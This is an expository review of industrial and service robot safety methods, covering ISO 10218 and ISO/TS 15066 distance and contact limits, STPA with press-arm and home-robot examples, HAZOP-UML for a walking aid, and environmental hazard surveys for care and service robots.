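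The person's movement makes up most of the total distance, so a fast reaction and short braking time matter more than the arm's own travel. A faster arm takes longer to stop. With the same reaction time and braking rate, an arm moving at 2 metres per second takes 0.6 seconds to brake and needs a total distance of 1.92 metres, while one moving at 0.25 metres per second needs only 0.31 metres. This is why a robot can slow down as someone approaches and keep working, instead of stopping as soon as the person enters the room.

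The integrator has to know the longest braking time, with the heaviest load and the arm in its most extended position. The sensors have to detect everyone, including someone crouching behind a pallet. A person who runs or falls towards the arm may be moving faster than the formula allows for. The distance addresses only the hazard from the robot's movement. An arm that stops 0.89 metres away while spraying paint satisfies the formula, but the paint may still reach the person.

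### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people instead of keeping it at a distance, so the integrator has to limit the harm that contact can do. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes a brief knock, after which the person can recoil, from trapping, in which the robot presses a body part against something solid. It sets lower limits for trapping because trapping is more dangerous.

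The 2016 specification sets different force limits for different parts of the body. For trapping, the limit is 65 newtons (about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object) for the face, 140 for the chest, hands and fingers, and 220 for the thighs. Most of the limits for a brief knock are twice as high. The specification gives no higher limit for brief knocks to the head, and designers should prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable.

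There are also limits on pressure, which is force divided by contact area. They come from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany, where researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which each point began to hurt. The limits are therefore meant to prevent pain as well as injury, but they are not based on tests of children or frail people.

The force limit alone is a poor guide to the safety of a robot holding a knife. If the arm pushes against someone's palm with 10 newtons, one-fourteenth of the force limit, a padded gripper with 10 square centimetres of contact exerts a pressure of 1 newton per square centimetre. At the same force, 2 centimetres of blade with an edge a fiftieth of a millimetre thick has a contact area of 0.004 square centimetres and exerts 2,500 newtons per square centimetre, nearly ten times the specification's limit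 of 260 for the palm. Sensors in the robot's joints would register the same 10 newtons in both cases.

The specification's pressure limit covers the knife if the integrator knows about the knife. The integrator can then cover the blade, keep people at a distance or put the fence back. The introduction to ISO (2025), Part 2 of the current ISO 10218, similarly contrasts a robot handling a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with one handling a large, harmless box of paper tissues. OSHA also warns that harmless-looking robots that carry as little as 3 kilograms can be part of very dangerous applications.

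The integrator also has to test the contacts, and OSHA lists a US technical report on how to do this for applications that limit power and force. Typically, the integrator works out where the robot could trap or hit someone, puts a measuring device there, runs the program and compares the reading with the limit. This works for a program that repeats the same movements. If the robot picks up an unfamiliar object or takes a new route, the earlier measurements may no longer apply.

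There is little good evidence on how safe this has been in practice. Suresh and colleagues coded 75.7% of the Ohio claims as involving collaborative robots, but the claims go back to 2001, before robots designed to work without fences were common, and the coding counted work such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. We can't tell from this figure whether fenced or unfenced robots hurt more people. The number of claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible, but they did not adjust for the number of robots in use, and technology also changed.

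### The 2025 edition

ISO published the first edition of ISO 10218 in 1992. It revised the part on robots in 2006 and again in 2011, when it also published a second part on robot systems and their integration. The 2016 specification added detail on collaborative work. ISO issued the current edition of both parts in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

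Part 1 now divides robots into two classes based on force, speed and mass. Class I robots have lower force and speed and are expected to be less hazardous. Most industrial robots fall into Class II and face stricter requirements, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), an article from a maker of safety equipment. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the US standards body, lists a new test for the maximum force of a Class I robot.

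The 2025 edition also explicitly sets out its safety functions, the control functions that protect people, such as monitoring a speed limit or preventing a restart. According to Nelson Shea, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few, and the new one requires more than 20. She says that many requirements were previously implied, and that writing them down makes it easier to compare manufacturers. Every manufacturer, including her own company, has some gaps to fill. She expects the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

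Both parts cover cybersecurity for the first time, because an intruder who can change a robot's settings could raise its speed limit or switch off a safeguard. OSHA advises employers to check for changes in safety settings by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the settings.

ISO moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2. The method for calculating the separation distance is now in a normative annex, which users must follow to comply with the standard. The contact limits are in an informative annex, which offers guidance.

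Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot", although manufacturers use it widely. ISO explains that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. The application includes the robot, its gripper or other tool, the workpieces, the program and the machinery around it. Part 1 treats the robot by itself as an incomplete machine. An arm sold as "collaborative" has some useful safety functions, but nobody has yet checked what it will hold or where it will stand.

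This is a sensible way to handle the knife, and it works well when the application stays the same for months, but a new workpiece or program can call for a new assessment. ISO says it cannot list every significant hazard because the hazards depend on the process, and it leaves the rest to the integrator. An owner who asks a home robot to slice bread and then carry soup changes the tool, the load and the program within minutes.

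### Household use

ISO 10218 does not apply to homes. ISO excludes "consumer products, as this is household use to which the public can have access" from Part 2. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) has the same exclusion and also leaves out hazards that arise when people of all ages or non-working adults have access to the robot. The standard is written for workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access, and where the people near the robot are working adults.

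Part 1 also excludes hazards from handling inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal, acids and bases, and from the movement of a platform that carries the robot. A robot arm on wheels that carries drain cleaner across a kitchen would therefore fall outside its scope for several reasons.

ANSI notes that designers can use the safety principles of ISO 10218 for other kinds of robot. Some apply easily to a home robot, which can have two-channel stops, a speed limit and padded joints, and whose maker can calculate a stopping distance. Others rely on people whom a household does not have, such as an integrator who lists the tasks and measures the forces. Factories also have technicians who lock the power off before reaching in to clear a jam, whereas at home a child may be the one who clears it.

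## STPA: looking for unsafe control actions (2004 onward)

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances. Whereas a HAZOP team looks for departures from what a plant should do, an STPA team starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause it. These include commands that a machine carries out exactly as its designers intended, so STPA should help with accidents like the chlorine release, in which the arm follows its instruction correctly.

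Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built the method on a theory of accidents that she published in 2004.

### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave its settings as they were and sound an alarm. It did so when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, but it happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through the relief valve.

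Every part met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. Holding the settings is a sensible response to many faults, but it is dangerous while a reaction is heating up. Leveson therefore separates reliability from safety. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own but judge its safety only in the plant where it will work.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes more cases. The Mars Polar Lander's software shut off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software stopped the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. On car ferries in Washington state, rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, so people could not drive the cars ashore.

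Leveson argues that such accidents are becoming more common, largely because of software. Physical materials limit how complicated a mechanical device can get, while programmers can easily write software that nobody fully understands. She calls this the curse of flexibility. Her evidence is mainly a series of accident reports, which show that working parts can combine to cause disasters but not how large a share of accidents happens this way.

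Leveson's model of accidents is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something has to keep the system within constraints such as a maximum pressure. This controller issues commands, which Leveson calls control actions, and receives feedback. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its information about the current state of whatever it controls. If that information is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even when it is working correctly.

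Controllers can be computers or people, including managers and regulators. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson applies the model to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. During a restart, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, which trapped the gas building up in the reactor. The operators added heat because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and they had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. Designers and operators believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid they used for warming. Tests had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again.

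### The four steps on the press arm

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. A loss can be anything the people concerned find unacceptable, which could include a smashed plate.

STPA also uses "hazard" differently from ISO 12100, under which the motion of the press arm is a hazard. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings and that the designers never want. The arm has to move to do its job, so its motion alone doesn't qualify, but its motion near a person does. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes such as "brake failure".

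For the press arm, the losses could be injury to a person and damage to the equipment. Two hazards lead to them:

- H1: the arm moves at full speed while a person is within its reach.
- H2: the press closes while a person or the gripper is inside it.

Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, such as "the press must not close while a person or the gripper is inside it".

The team then draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the press cell, a supervisor gives technicians procedures and production targets. The technicians start, stop and reset the cell controller, the computer that runs the arm. The cell controller sends the arm commands to move or stop, and receives the arm's position and the state of the gate.

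In the HAZOP example, the press ran on its own timer. The diagram would show no arrow from the cell controller to the press, which makes it obvious that the press receives no information about where the arm is. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. An arrow means only that a command can be sent. The recipient may not follow it, as when a technician ignores a procedure.

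**Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command in turn and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Here they are for "stop the arm":

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The cell controller does not stop the arm when a technician walks in during automatic operation | H1 |
| Given | The cell controller stops the arm while the gripper is in the press and the press is about to close | H2 |
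| Too early, too late or out of order | The cell controller stops the arm two seconds after the gate opens | H1 |
| Ended too soon or held too long | The cell controller ends the stop while the technician is still inside | H1 |

The second row is a case in which stopping, the standard response in a fenced cell, is the dangerous action.

Every unsafe control action needs a context, such as "while the technician is still inside", because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The context has to describe the true state of the cell, even if the controller's information is wrong or incomplete.

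They also state that the four types are provably complete. That covers the ways in which a command can be unsafe, but the team still has to find the circumstances. One systematic way is a context table, which lists the variables that matter and works through every combination. With two variables, the table for "stop the arm" in automatic operation has four rows:

| Person inside the fence | Gripper in the press | Is it unsafe to stop? | Is it unsafe not to stop? |
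|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes, the press may close on the gripper | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, the press may close and throw out fragments | Yes |

Both choices in the last row are unsafe, so better software for the arm can't solve the problem. The design has to change, for example so that one command stops both the arm and the press.

The third row is also wrong when the arm is already pinning someone, as in the 1984 Michigan accident, because stopping it can leave the person trapped. The team needs to add a variable for whether the arm is pinning someone and a third hazard for a trapped person, though nothing in the four-row table shows that these are missing.

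Each new variable multiplies the number of rows:

| Variables in the table | Calculation | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Person inside; gripper in the press | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Also whether the arm is pinning someone | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Also the mode: automatic, programming or clearing a jam | 8 × 3 | 24 |
| Also the number of blanks in the gripper: none, one or two | 24 × 3 | 72 |

With four types to consider in each row, the team now has 288 questions to answer for a single command, and 2,880 for a cell with ten such commands. It can strike out impossible rows, such as one with a person pinned in an empty cell, and merge rows with the same answer. But it has to check before merging, because some rows that look alike need different answers. In programming mode, for example, a person is supposed to be inside while the arm moves slowly, so "always stop when someone is inside" would be the wrong rule.

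**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team asks why the cell controller might issue an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not work.

Suppose two technicians enter the cell to clear a jam. One leaves, closes the gate and presses the reset button, not realising that the other is crouching behind the press. The cell controller gets its information from the gate and the button, so its process model shows an empty cell and it ends the stop. All the equipment works, but the cell lacks a way to detect the second technician, such as a floor scanner or a key that each person takes inside. In the other sort of scenario, the controller sends the stop command on time, but a worn brake lets the arm travel too far.

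Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 landing in Moscow in which missing feedback and the pilots' actions together caused a crash. A Tupolev aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, from deploying. The pilots assumed the reversers were working and raised the engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

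They warn teams not to reduce such stories to a list of single causes like "sensor failure", because that would turn STPA into failure modes and effects analysis, an older method in which engineers ask how each component could fail.

STPA does not require estimates of probability, unlike the risk assessment in ISO 12100. Leveson and Thomas argue that people judge the likelihood of unusual events badly and that software has no failure rate to measure. They have seen engineers wrongly dismiss plausible scenarios as extremely unlikely. Without probabilities, however, a team can rank its findings by how bad the loss would be but has little help in deciding which of several possible injuries to address first.

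### A collaborative robot and a mammography robot

ISO's standards tell integrators to assess risks but don't require a particular way of finding hazards. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) proposed STPA for this purpose and tried it on a mobile robot.

Lesage's *Considering human/machine interactions*, published by the University of York in England, gives a more general example, an STPA of a cell in which an operator hands a component to a collaborative robot for processing. Several of the unsafe control actions concern the handover. The robot might grab the component before the operator has let go, which keeps the operator in a dangerous area, or release it before it is secure. An early release might happen because the component is too heavy or slippery, or because the software doesn't check the grip. The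 analysis also covers a failure to train an operator, perhaps because nobody noticed that a new starter needed training.

A force test on the robot would find few of these problems, and Lesage concludes that STPA suits such robots well. But he found the short list of hazards too abstract to relate directly to safety constraints. Working through every combination produced a very large number of actions and causes, and he found no criterion for judging when the list was complete. The causes were also imprecise because the cell was generic and the analysts had not defined the manufacturing process.

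*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on a well-defined process. Mammography patients have to hold awkward positions during the X-ray. Some people with little upper-body strength can't do this, and staff can't support them because of the radiation. MammoBot, a research prototype, supports the patient with two robot arms. The team worked out an eight-step procedure with radiographers, roboticists and people with experience of limited mobility.

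Stefanakos and colleagues first used SHARD, a HAZOP-like method for computer systems, to look for technical and procedural deviations at each step. They then used STPA only to find unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient. A radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it is stable, or approve the robot's planned movement without checking the safety margins. A patient might fail to report discomfort, or might move away before the arms have returned to a safe position. The team also listed seven errors that could happen at any step, such as trusting the automation too much. Errors clustered in the steps where the robot detects the patient's posture and moves its arms.

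Many of the hazards came from bad timing or misunderstanding while all the equipment was working. Stefanakos and colleagues tightened their existing requirements and added seven new ones. For example, the robot must wait for a stabilisation period after any change in posture, and check conditions again after an interruption. They chose such measures so that safety would depend less on people timing their actions perfectly, which is sensible when a patient may meet the robot only once every three years. They have not yet shown that the changes reduce accidents.

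Stefanakos and colleagues based the STPA on the procedure because they considered the range of possible human actions "finite but large". They used the eight steps to decide which actions to consider. The study can't show whether STPA or SHARD is better, because the team used the two methods for different tasks.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons they know of with fault trees, failure mode methods and HAZOP, STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. They developed or teach the method, so independent evidence is important.

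Some of the evidence on STPA comes from a 2014 study of an uncrewed Japanese spacecraft, which Kim summarises in slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. STPA found all the causes in an existing fault tree analysis, plus others that involved design flaws, software errors and interactions. This is encouraging, but a longer list is partly to be expected because analysts using STPA look for more kinds of cause. The longer list also doesn't show how many of the extra scenarios were realistic.

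Writing in 2026, Leveson is more cautious about the research. She says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, that the systems studied are often very simple, and that the comparisons often set experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners. Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) also reported, in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, that real-world examples and reviews of STPA were still hard to find.

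The comparison she considers best is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a system that removes carbon dioxide from a gas stream at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant started up, a qualified team led by people with decades of experience carried out a HAZOP. Reviewers checked the results, and the HAZOP produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, caused in part by a requirement the HAZOP had missed, that a valve supplying seal gas must close whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down automatically.

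A qualified STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only the general design information available before start-up. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. According to Leveson, the most significant difference was in what the HAZOP had not adequately considered.

The HAZOP may have missed the requirement because the design did not include a command to close the valve in that situation, so there was no intended behaviour from which the plant could deviate. An STPA team that listed "close the valve" as a command would have to ask when not giving it could be dangerous. A good HAZOP team might still have found the problem another way, for example by tracing what happens to every flow during a shutdown.

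This is a much fairer test than comparing experts with beginners, and a real fire showed that the missing requirement mattered. But it covers only one system, where the HAZOP was already known to have missed something. HAZOP might look better on a system chosen for an accident that an STPA had missed. Studies like this can show that STPA sometimes catches what an expert HAZOP overlooks, but not how often that happens or how often the reverse does.

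### When the controller is a trained network

To use STPA, a team must be able to draw the controller and name its commands. This is difficult for a robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to get a high score. The trained network may turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, with no separate part for planning or avoiding obstacles.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such controllers. It keeps the first step, listing losses and hazards, but divides the mission into phases instead of drawing the control structure. Analysts identify unsafe actions in each phase, then look for loss scenarios by experiment, disturbing the robot with sensor noise, slow motors or wind, for example. They use the results to limit where the robot may operate or to train it further.

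Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest. It learned the whole flight over 20 million time steps, and the team divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In the obstacle test, the drone had to fly past a tree in different winds:

| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
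| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Without wind, replacing the single tree with a group of three cut the success rate to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those of its initial training, with obstacles of a fixed size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second. They also gave it further training in stronger winds but do not report the results.

The conclusion is too generous. The team flew the drone 20 times in the scenarios it describes in detail. If the 95% also comes from 20 flights, there was one failure, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. On some flights in still air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres permitted. The team had listed this as a hazard but counted those flights as successes because the drone did not crash.

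The adaptation still gives engineers a useful way to examine a controller they can't read. But it finds loss scenarios by testing a finished controller, so it largely loses one of STPA's main attractions, that designers can use it before the system exists. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that tests may miss rare cases, that a simulation may differ from reality, and that experts still have to divide the mission by hand. Their tests could find the problem with wind because somebody had included wind. The experts also had a set mission to divide, while a home robot gets a new one with each request.

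### "Carry out the user's request"

STPA has advantages in open settings. A team can include the owner, a child and the robot's software in one diagram, and treat an unfamiliar home as a set of contexts. Asking what information the robot needs also helps designers plan for places they have never seen. For example, if carrying a pan is dangerous when someone is behind the robot, the robot needs a sensor that covers that area.

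The first step also works for a home robot. A designer can write "a person breathes toxic gas released by the robot's actions" as a hazard without knowing the jobs the robot will do. The difficulty comes when the team has to list the commands. If the diagram has one command, "carry out the user's request", the four types look like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The robot does not carry out a request when someone needs the result, such as an inhaler |
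| Given | The robot carries out a request when the result would hurt someone |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot carries out a request at a time when that would hurt someone |
| Ended too soon or held too long | The robot stops halfway, or keeps going, when that would hurt someone |

These are all true of any robot. Inverting the second row gives the constraint "the robot must not carry out a request when the result would hurt someone", which an engineer can neither build nor test. Leveson and Thomas warn against labels as vague as "Command". They also warn against using the word "unsafe" to define a hazard because the definition becomes circular, as it does here with "would hurt someone".

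The team could list the robot's motor commands instead, such as "close the gripper" and "tilt the wrist". This list is short and complete, but the contexts are much harder to list. Tilting the wrist is harmless if the robot is holding a watering can over a plant, but it releases chlorine if the robot is holding bleach over a bucket of acidic cleaner. The context table for "tilt the wrist" needs variables for what is in the bottle, what is in the bucket, whether anyone is nearby, and much else. Twenty yes-or-no variables would give 1,048,576 rows, and the table would show the chlorine hazard only if someone had thought to include the bucket's contents as a variable.

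The most promising level lies between these extremes, where the maker gives the robot a fixed set of skills, such as pouring, cutting, wiping and carrying. For "pour", the team can write the unsafe control action "the robot pours a liquid into another liquid with which it reacts dangerously". A HAZOP could miss this hazard, because pouring is what the user asked for. Engineers can then build in the constraint that the robot must identify both liquids before it pours and refuse if it can't.

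The team still has to think of such contexts for every skill, and the York analysts found no test for whether their list was complete, even for a robot that only took components from an operator. In a home, the contexts also depend on earlier requests. Putting a towel on a cold hob is harmless, and so is switching on an empty hob. But if the owner asks the robot to put a towel on the hob before lunch and to switch the hob on before dinner, it may start a fire unless the table for "switch on the hob" includes objects left on it.

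## First hazard analyses of care and service robots (2010 to 2025)

From about 2010, several European research groups tried hazard analysis methods from chemical plants and factories on robots for patients, care-home residents and café customers. Like the press arm, each of these robots had only a few jobs. But they would work in places that no integrator had prepared, among untrained people, and some had to touch people to do their work.

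### Guide words for a walking aid

A HAZOP team at a chemical plant can read flow and temperature off a pipe drawing. A robot that helps someone out of a chair has no such drawing, so Guiochet described its tasks in Unified Modeling Language (UML), a set of standard diagrams that software engineers use. He calls the combined method HAZOP-UML.

His main example is MIRAS, a prototype walking aid for elderly people who need more help than an ordinary wheeled walker gives. It has a mobile base and a moving handlebar. It helps the patient stand up, walk and sit down, and it alerts staff to problems such as fatigue or an abnormal heartbeat.

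The analyst first writes use cases, which describe each service the robot provides and the conditions that must hold. "Standing up" has nine conditions:

- Beforehand, the patient is sitting, the robot is in front of the patient, it is waiting for this operation, and its battery has enough charge to help the patient up and down again.
- Throughout, the patient holds both handles, the robot is in standing-up mode, and the patient's heartbeat and other readings are acceptable.
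- Afterwards, the patient is standing and the robot is in a mode in which it responds to the patient's push.

Applying six guide words to each condition gives the 54 possible deviations. The table below lists the six for "the robot is in front of the patient". The accident in the first row is Guiochet's example, and the other rows show how an analyst might continue.

| Guide word | Meaning | Possible deviation |
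|---|---|---|
| No | The robot does not check the condition | The patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, strains and falls |
| Other than | The check gives the wrong answer | The robot is in front of the wrong person |
| As well as | The check is right, but something unexpected is also true | The robot is in front of the patient, and so is a footstool |
| Part of | The robot checks only part of the condition | The robot is in front of the patient but turned sideways |
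| Early | The check comes too soon | The robot rolls back after the check |
| Late | The check comes too late | The patient is already pulling on the handles |

The analyst also draws sequence diagrams, which show the exchanges between patient and robot in order. In the diagram for standing up, the patient grips the handles, the robot detects the grip, the patient pulls, and the robot helps the patient rise and then switches to walking mode. The analyst applies the guide words to the order, timing and content of each exchange. For example, applying "before" to the last step shows that the robot might switch to walking mode while the patient is still half out of the chair.

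Guiochet reports results from three projects. The robots in the other two, PHRIENDS and SAPHARI, were arms on wheels that shared factory floors with workers. These are the combined totals for use cases and sequence diagrams:

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
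| Hazards in the final list | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. Assuming ten eight-hour days, the SAPHARI analyst considered a deviation about every two minutes. This pace was possible because 94% of the combinations yielded nothing, compared with only 55% in PHRIENDS, which had a similar robot. Each project had a different analyst, and they may have used the guide words differently, which could explain part of the gap.

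An ordinary HAZOP is carried out by a team meeting together, but here one trained analyst did most of the work and a colleague reviewed it. The experts checked the diagrams at the beginning and the lists of hazards, recommendations and assumptions at the end. For MIRAS, hospital doctors helped check the diagrams.

A safety analyst and robotics experts had already searched for MIRAS's hazards in a workshop. The HAZOP-UML analysis found every hazard on their list and others, such as a patient falling without an alarm going off and the robot getting in the way of medical staff in an emergency. But the comparison can't reveal hazards that both searches missed. Guiochet says that no single technique finds every hazard and that he cannot formally prove that his guide words are sufficient.

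He also admits narrower limits. The method covers only hazards from the robot's tasks and interactions, so engineers need other methods for hazards such as electrocution. The diagrams don't explicitly include the surroundings, although a task that is safe in good light may be dangerous in the dark. The footstool in the table came from imagination, and nothing in the diagrams would have suggested it. Turning hundreds of table rows into a sensible list of hazards also takes expertise.

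Guiochet considers HAZOP-UML simple and says that engineers from several fields learned it in a few days. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* rates it as highly relevant but demanding in practice, because it requires drawing UML diagrams.

### What else is in the room

In *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014), Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England reviewed earlier studies of service robots and found that these covered only hazards tied to the robot's task. They thought that leaving out the robot's surroundings was a serious problem. MIRAS, for example, can drive itself across a room to a patient who calls it, but its published analysis listed no hazards from unrelated things on the way. A HAZOP of a therapeutic robot for disabled children also left out such hazards.

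Guiochet's later, fuller list of 16 hazards for MIRAS includes collisions with people other than the patient, so the criticism was slightly too strong. But the list does not mention furniture, pets or the state of the floor.

The Bristol team had run into the problem in 2011, when they held six sessions to analyse a design for a robot waiter that would take an order, fetch the drink from a bar and deliver it. They used the guide words of SHARD, the HAZOP-like method for computer systems that the mammography team later chose. These worked well for internal faults, which might cause the arm to knock over other drinks, or to smash a cup against a storage door that had failed to open and leave sharp pieces on the floor.

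However, the team kept drifting away from the guide words because they could not judge the consequences of a fault without knowing what was near the robot. A robot that crosses the room too fast might knock over a chair or hit a child, but the method did not prompt the team to list nearby objects and people. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that a set of guide words can look so complete that a manufacturer believes the hazard list is complete too.

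They therefore separated the robot's mission, such as serving drinks, from non-mission interactions. These are contacts with things in the surroundings that are unrelated to the task, such as a dog that runs in front of the robot or a wet patch on the floor. The team suspected that coping with these interactions might make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do.

This also let them distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. Makers of an automatic machine, such as a driverless train on a closed track, keep non-mission interactions out by controlling the surroundings, or leave them to a human supervisor. An autonomous robot has to handle them itself. On this view, a fence around a press arm protects people from the arm and also spares the designer from having to consider non-mission interactions, such as an encounter with a dog.

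### Types and instances of hazard

Nobody can list everything a robot might encounter in a café over ten years. Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that a hazard analysis can still cover every type of hazard if the types are defined so that everything must fall into one of them. The analysts then have to use their own knowledge to supply the instances, meaning the particular things and events of each type.

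Their method, the environmental survey, uses such types as guide words. Here they are with examples from a survey for a care home:

| Group | Types | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other | Corridor, polished tiles, full-height mirror, water from fire sprinklers |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, line, surface, volume (fixed, movable or moving) | Lamp, cable, spilt beads, wheelchair |
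| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic machines, autonomous systems and other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, guide dog, child who plays with the robot |

The argument for completeness is that everything around the robot is either background or an object. The robot's sensors will perceive any object as roughly a point, a line, a surface or a volume, and the object either moves with a purpose or doesn't. An "other" category covers background features that fit nowhere else. For each instance, the analysts record how the robot might interact with it, how that could go wrong, what harm could follow and what would prevent it.

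The team admits that the choice of types is arbitrary. The types suit collisions and falls best because they sort objects by shape and movement, so a bottle of bleach and a bottle of water are both small movable volumes. The care-home survey lists leaking gas under ambient conditions, but only because its author thought of it. The types may be complete, but the list of hazards still depends on who does the analysis.

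### Three small trials

The first two trials took place at a workshop in September 2011, with young researchers from INTRO, a European project on human-robot interaction. A group of four spent under two hours on the robot waiter. They found that it could slip on spilt liquid or broken glass and then fall over or lose track of its position, and that a doorstep could tip it onto people. They proposed slower travel and a sensor that detects irregularities in the floor. But they needed the developers' help to finish, and they left one worksheet column empty because it was hard to fill in.

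Another group, with no training in hazard analysis, analysed a robot that helps a rescuer search a collapsed building and clear rubble off victims. Their worksheet covers vertical drops and burning rooms, which the robot might enter or fail to report. To stop the robot falling over an edge, they suggested securing it with hooks on its back or an explosive bolt. An explosive bolt near trapped people would be a new hazard, and ISO 12100's loop is supposed to catch such side effects. Dogramadzi and colleagues report that neither the researchers nor their supervisors knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the results.

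The longest trial was a 2012 master's project on a robot that guides care-home residents while they rest a hand on top of it. The student compiled the list of features by brainstorming, without visiting a care home. The worksheet for staircases includes the robot falling and hitting its user, and its wheels spinning against a stair until they are hot enough to burn someone. The proposed measures follow ISO's three-step method and include a sensor that points at the floor, a baby gate, user training and a care home without stairs, though a manufacturer would rarely be able to arrange the last of these.

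The workshop participants said the method made them consider things they might otherwise have missed. This is weak evidence, because no second group analysed the same robots without the survey, and no trial covered a whole application. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested their central claim, that the method can identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards in a given place. Their diagnosis is the stronger part of the work, because the gap they found in the waiter analysis is easy to recognise in other studies.

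### Rules that the robot checks while it works

Two of the same researchers helped develop a different approach, which turns the results of the hazard analysis into software on the robot. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) turned safety requirements into rules called safety policies. A separate safety layer runs these rules continuously and can slow or block any motor, whatever the task program commands.

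One rule slows the robot if it is carrying an object and detects a person. Because sensors are unreliable, the designers also have to decide how confident the robot must be that someone is there. They multiply a weight for the severity of the harm (1.5 for medium) by a weight for who could be hurt (0.5 for a direct risk to one person), which gives 0.75. A rule that permits a movement would then require 75% confidence that it is safe to move, while a rule that restricts a movement would require only the remaining 25%, as confidence that there is danger. The robot therefore needs less evidence to slow down when the hazard is more serious.

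Woodman and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, based on a small set of hazards, and expected to revise them.

The team tried the system on a simulated robot that collects parts, sorts them into good and bad, and sometimes takes a part from a person's hand. The analysis produced 22 rules, including seven that the team had not found with SHARD's guide words alone. Those seven came from a checklist the team wrote by imagining a robot in a factory, a restaurant and a home. The checklist includes rugs, glass walkways, deaf users who can't hear a spoken warning, and children who climb on the robot. The seven rules respond to fire, a wet floor, a sudden drop and an unexpected change in weight, among other things.

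To test the safety layer, Woodman and colleagues inserted a false command to drive forward while the robot stood at a table. The rule for tables blocked the command, which they say was to be expected because the rule always applies when the robot detects a table. The test shows that the rules can override a faulty program, but not whether 22 rules are enough.

Speed is another concern, because the system took an average of 218 milliseconds to restrict the motors after a person stepped in front of the robot. The robot moved at only 0.15 metres per second, so it travelled about 3 centimetres in that time, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 35 centimetres. A faster robot would add to the danger.

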